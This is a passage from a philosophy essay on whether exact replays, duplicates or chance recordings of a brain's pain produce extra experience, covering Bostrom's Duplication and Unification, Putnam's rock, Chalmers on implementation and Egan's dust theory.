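Supervenience as defined earlier does not settle this. It requires two systems with the same base to have the same experience, but that can mean either two experiences exactly alike or a single shared one, just as two people who own the same book may have a copy each or share one. Anciaux is right about the version of Standish's view in which the original activity hurts and an exact repetition does not, because activity alone then does not fix experience. But Standish could say that all eleven runs share a single pain, as eleven libraries can hold a single novel, so no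 run differs from any other. The same minute of pain would then occur on eleven separate occasions, which is hard to reconcile with the natural thought that a pain happens at a particular time.

Stathis Papaioannou argued that two computers running his mind would produce only one experience. He could not know which computer he was on, and it would make no difference to him if one stopped or a third started, so there would "effectively" be only one conscious moment. This shows that he could not count the runs from the inside, but there could still be more than one experience, just as the cell next to a prisoner's may be occupied even if he has no way to tell.

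Marchal thought that both sides were partly right. He said that if 100 computers run his mind, there is one experience, but he would still want 1 of them rather than 99 to go on to a "hellish" experience. Meeker asked how this could be. If one computer goes on to the hellish experience and the other 99 continue alike, there are only two different streams of experience, so the chance of hell might be 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 100. Counting streams gives the same chance if 99 computers go to hell together, so it gives no reason to share Marchal's preference, which makes sense only if the number of runs matters. His preference gives no reason to count replays, though, because the runs in his example can turn out differently, while a recording always ends the same way.

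### Duplication and Unification

In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences, a view he called Duplication, or only one, which he called Unification. He defended Duplication partly on moral grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, which he found implausible.

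His argument becomes stronger if the universe is infinite, as he thought the cosmological evidence suggested. Random processes would then almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification is true, every possible pain would exist whatever we did, so we could never cause or prevent any.

Bruno Marchal (2008) called this "wishful thinking". The complaint has some force, since a morally unwelcome conclusion can still be true. Marchal's own solution was that ethics survives even if every experience occurs, because some histories are more common than others. But how common a history is can hardly matter to ethics if exact repetitions never count.

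Bostrom also had an argument against Unification that does not depend on ethics. Astronomers measure the cosmic background radiation, a faint glow left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments will read 3.1 degrees. We can trust our reading because accurate readings are far more common than mistaken ones. If exact duplicates counted only once, as Unification holds, there would be about as many experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, and our reading would be no evidence of the true temperature. This seems the better argument, because the reason for believing in an infinite universe comes from such measurements, so anyone who combines that belief with Unification undermines the evidence for it.

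Another of his objections is less fair. He says that if Unification were true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that occurs nowhere else, and stop at 10:34. That follows only if a duplicate brain produces no experience. If matching brains share an experience, yours would have one throughout.

For the man with the kidney stone, Duplication implies that the tenth replay is as bad as the first. Because the recording contains no memory of earlier replays, he can neither dread the next one nor get used to it. Unification implies that the laboratory does no further harm by replaying the recording, provided the replays match exactly. A second kidney stone in a living patient would never produce exactly the same experience, so nobody could use Unification to excuse ordinary cruelty unless exact duplicates existed elsewhere.

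The laboratory may have to decide without knowing which view is right. Let *p* be the probability that replays carry experience at all, and *q* the probability that, if they do, each one counts separately. The expected extra pain from *n* one-minute replays is then

*n* × *p* × *q* minutes

With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5, the expected agony from ten replays is half a minute. But replays may be easy to run, and for 10,000 of them the figure is 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. Someone who thinks that recordings are probably not conscious could still object to playing this one many times.

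### When one experience becomes two

Duplicates that run side by side raise a further difficulty. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program, and splits it in two:

1. Current flows along a wire.
2. We imagine a plane that divides the wire lengthwise, with no current crossing it.
3. Someone slides a thin insulating sheet into the wire along that plane.
4. Someone cuts through the sheet and moves the two halves far apart.

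Once every part has been divided in the same way, there are two computers and, according to Duplication, two experiences. An imaginary plane cannot have produced the second experience, and separating the halves seems to come too late to have produced it. Bostrom concludes that it appeared when the insulation was added. Before then, if something had blocked the upper half of the wire, current would have flowed into the lower half. Afterwards, the two halves could have behaved differently.

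The sheet blocks no current that was flowing, so it changes only what *could* have happened. Someone who believes that unused possibilities never affect experience therefore cannot accept Bostrom's answer. She has to say that there were two experiences before the sheet went in, that there was still only one afterwards, or that such questions have no definite answer. None of this affects the ten replays, which happen one after another.

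### The reel on the shelf

Most people would say that a recording has to run before it can hurt anyone. Kellett's best reason for doubting this was the block universe, the view that past, present and future all exist equally. On this view, Bogart's performance in 1942 is as real as anything happening today, just as Morocco is as real as California. Nothing moves through the block, and the block never changes. If we take this seriously, Kellett wrote in LizR's thread, we are "nothing more than conscious recordings". Standish called this a fair point.

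The comparison shows that being part of something unchanging cannot rule out consciousness, since otherwise nobody in a block universe would be conscious. But an unplayed reel is also static in another sense. A block universe contains change in the sense that things differ from one time to another, just as a motionless road can be higher at one end than the other. Bogart's brain differs a great deal from one time to the next, while the reel on the shelf stays almost the same over time. Its frames differ only from one place to another along the strip.

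The block also contains causal relations between moments, which a reel lacks. These relations remain even if all times exist. The frames of the reel resemble one another only because they all come from the same brain, just as two photographs of a falling vase come from one fall, although neither photograph caused the other.

Kellett could reply that experience requires neither time nor causes. He referred to the physicist Julian Barbour, who suggested that each state of the world is complete in itself and contains a "time capsule", a set of records that gives the impression of a past. Meeker thought the states still needed an order, which they could get if each contained information about the ones before it. Kellett agreed that this would order them, but said distinct states were not needed in the first place.

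If he is right, a single frame might be enough for an experience. But a frame of the neural recording lists only which neurons fired in one millisecond. A brain stores much of its past in the strengths of its synapses, which the recording leaves out. A frame that included the synapses would be a better candidate for a time capsule, but someone would still have to show that containing a record of a past is enough for feeling anything.

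If an unplayed reel counted as conscious, the laboratory would also have to avoid making a reel of a painful experience, because the harm would come from making it. If the states are enough, playing them adds nothing, and destroying the reel after a year doesn't shorten the pain, because its duration depends only on what the frames contain. On Duplication, a technician who copied the reel as a backup would cause a second minute of agony without switching on the equipment.

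### A record of nobody

Standish thought the hard case was a recording that arose by chance. Suppose random molecular motion produces exactly the sequence of brain states the man would have had, but he never existed. Then there is no earlier process that the experience could belong to. Standish noted that the case is easy if reality is large enough to contain every possible conscious moment, because the experience then exists anyway, but he asked what to say if reality is smaller.

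The case separates two views that agree about ordinary replays:

| View | Pain in the original and ten replays | Pain in one chance run with no original |
|---|---|---|
| Each run has its own experience | 11 minutes | 1 minute |
| All matching runs share one experience | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Recordings feel nothing | 1 minute | None |

Someone who says that replays add no pain may therefore mean either that the replays share the original pain or that they have none. The total pain is the same on both views if there was an original, but she has to choose between them if there wasn't.

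A minute of the neural recording described earlier contains about 5 × 10^15 bits. If each bit had an even chance of being right, the chance of getting them all right would be one in 2^(5 × 10^15). In an infinite universe, even a match this unlikely would almost certainly happen somewhere.

If molecules happened to form a working brain, its neurons would then drive one another in the usual way, and its odd origin would be no reason to deny that it was conscious. In Standish's case, however, chance supplies every state. Bostrom draws a similar distinction for a computer with unreliable parts. He thinks the computer ran its program if the parts could have failed but none did, whereas a chance process only mimicked the program if they failed and happened to give the right outputs. His distinction would also be a reason to deny that Marchal's lucky Alice was conscious once all her gates had failed.

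Inherently unreliable parts fall between these cases. Bostrom describes an AND gate that gives the correct output 99% of the time. A run of 1,000 steps with such gates would be correct throughout about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99^1000). He thinks it would be arbitrary to choose a level of reliability at which experience suddenly appears. He suggests that such a run might contain 0.85 of an experience, with the same quality as a whole one. The quantity of experience would fall to zero as the gates approached pure chance.

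Bostrom says that 0.3 of a pain is less pain in the same sense that one sufferer is less than two. But we can say who is missing when there is one sufferer instead of two, and we can't when there is 0.3 of a pain instead of one. His alternative, that it is indeterminate whether the program ran, may be easier to accept. If Bostrom is right that there can be fractions of an experience, Chalmers's argument from fading qualia is weaker. As surgeons replaced a man's neurons, the quantity of his experience could shrink while its quality stayed the same, so he would not be mistaken about how anything looked to him.

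### Putnam's rock

An accidental record seems to require an enormous coincidence. In a 1988 book, Putnam argued in effect that no coincidence is needed, because almost any object goes through the right states if we choose what its states stand for. His argument, which Chalmers (1996) quotes in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, concerns finite-state automata. These are abstract machines with a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which. It runs as follows:

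1. Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, and call its states in the seven successive minutes s1 to s7. The radiation that reaches the rock keeps changing, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice.
2. Choose an automaton that alternates between two states, so that it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.
3. Let A stand for "s1, s3, s5 or s7", and let B stand for "s2, s4 or s6".
4. The rock has then gone through the automaton's states in the right order.

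We could do the same with the 60,000 milliseconds of the man's pain by pairing each recorded state with what the rock was doing at some moment. If such a match were enough for experience, this rock would be in agony, just as Bishop's rock would have his robot's experiences. This rock would also have every other experience for which someone could write such a list.

Chalmers replied that Putnam's rock matches only a *trace* of the automaton, the states it goes through on one run. Bishop later built an argument on this weaker claim. Chalmers argued that to implement an automaton, a system must satisfy conditionals such as "if it were in the state that stands for A, however it got there, it would go on to a state that stands for B". A slightly different gust of wind could have put the rock into a state that isn't on Putnam's list. The conditionals must also cover states that the automaton never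 entered on that run, which Putnam's list omits.

Chalmers then showed that these demands are easier to meet than they look. A rock can meet them if it has a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock's states can stand for the automaton's actual run when the dial is at 1, for a run from some unused state when it is at 2, and so on until every state is covered. A clock with a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs. This is a problem for the idea that requiring reliability would exclude recordings, because a reel in a good projector is a kind of clock.

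Chalmers's solution was to require structure inside each state. In what he called a combinatorial-state automaton, each state has many parts, each part corresponds to a different region of the physical system, and the next value of each part depends on the present values of the others. A machine with 100 parts that can each be on or off has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30. It must be set up to respond correctly in all of them, even though a run of 1,000 steps visits at most 1,000. Hardly any rock meets this requirement. A replay doesn't meet it either, because changing one neuron has no effect on what the others do next. Chalmers remarked that a videotape of his life might go through the same states as he did, but would not be a cognitive system.

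This is a good answer to Putnam, but it leaves two difficulties. First, Chalmers shows that a rock does not run the program, but he does not explain why experience should depend on conditionals that never come into play, which was Maudlin's question. He says in a note that this question needs its own discussion. Second, the philosopher Shagrir argues that theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. If implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds, and we would have trouble counting experiences even without copies or replays.

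Kellett is in a harder position, because he thought that states were enough without any conditionals. He could say that a rock does not contain the man's pattern of firings in any ordinary sense. But he also allowed that a film or a computer memory could hold the pattern, and a memory chip resembles a firing neuron only under a code. So he would need a rule that allows the engineer's code but not Putnam's. Chalmers doubted that an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could provide such a rule.

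### Dust

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) explores what might follow without such a rule. Its hero, Paul Durham, runs a computer simulation of himself, called a Copy, and computes its states in the wrong order. The Copy notices nothing odd. Durham concludes that a mind's states could be scattered through space and time like dust and the mind would still experience them in order. Any cloud of random events would then contain every possible observer.

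*Dust*, a web page about the novel, objects that nobody could calculate the Copy's final state, complete with memories, without first calculating the states that led to it. In *The Dust Theory*, his FAQ about the book, Egan concedes that this is almost certainly right, but suggests that Durham could have calculated those states in some obscure code instead. He also accepts that the experiments prove nothing, since the Copy would report the same memories whatever had happened in between.

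The obvious objection is that scattered states do not cause one another. Egan answers that, according to the theory, causality is only correlation between states. But even someone who thinks causes are only regularities has to distinguish them from coincidences. The regularities in a working brain hold repeatedly and under many conditions, whereas those in the dust appear only after someone selects the grains that fit. A commenter in the forum discussion *Getting over dust theory* ignores the theory because nobody can interact with a scattered mind. That is a sensible reason not to plan around such minds, but it does not show that they feel nothing.

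Egan does not take the dust theory very seriously, and he objects that our world is too orderly for it. If every arrangement of dust that contained an observer were real, arrangements that surrounded the observer with chaos would outnumber those with uniform laws by billions to one. We should then expect to see chaos, but we do not. Kellett raised a similar problem for Marchal's theory, in which every possible program runs. Papaioannou replied that a program for a world full of miracles would need a vast amount of extra code to specify them. This reply does not work for the dust theory, because dust has no programs.
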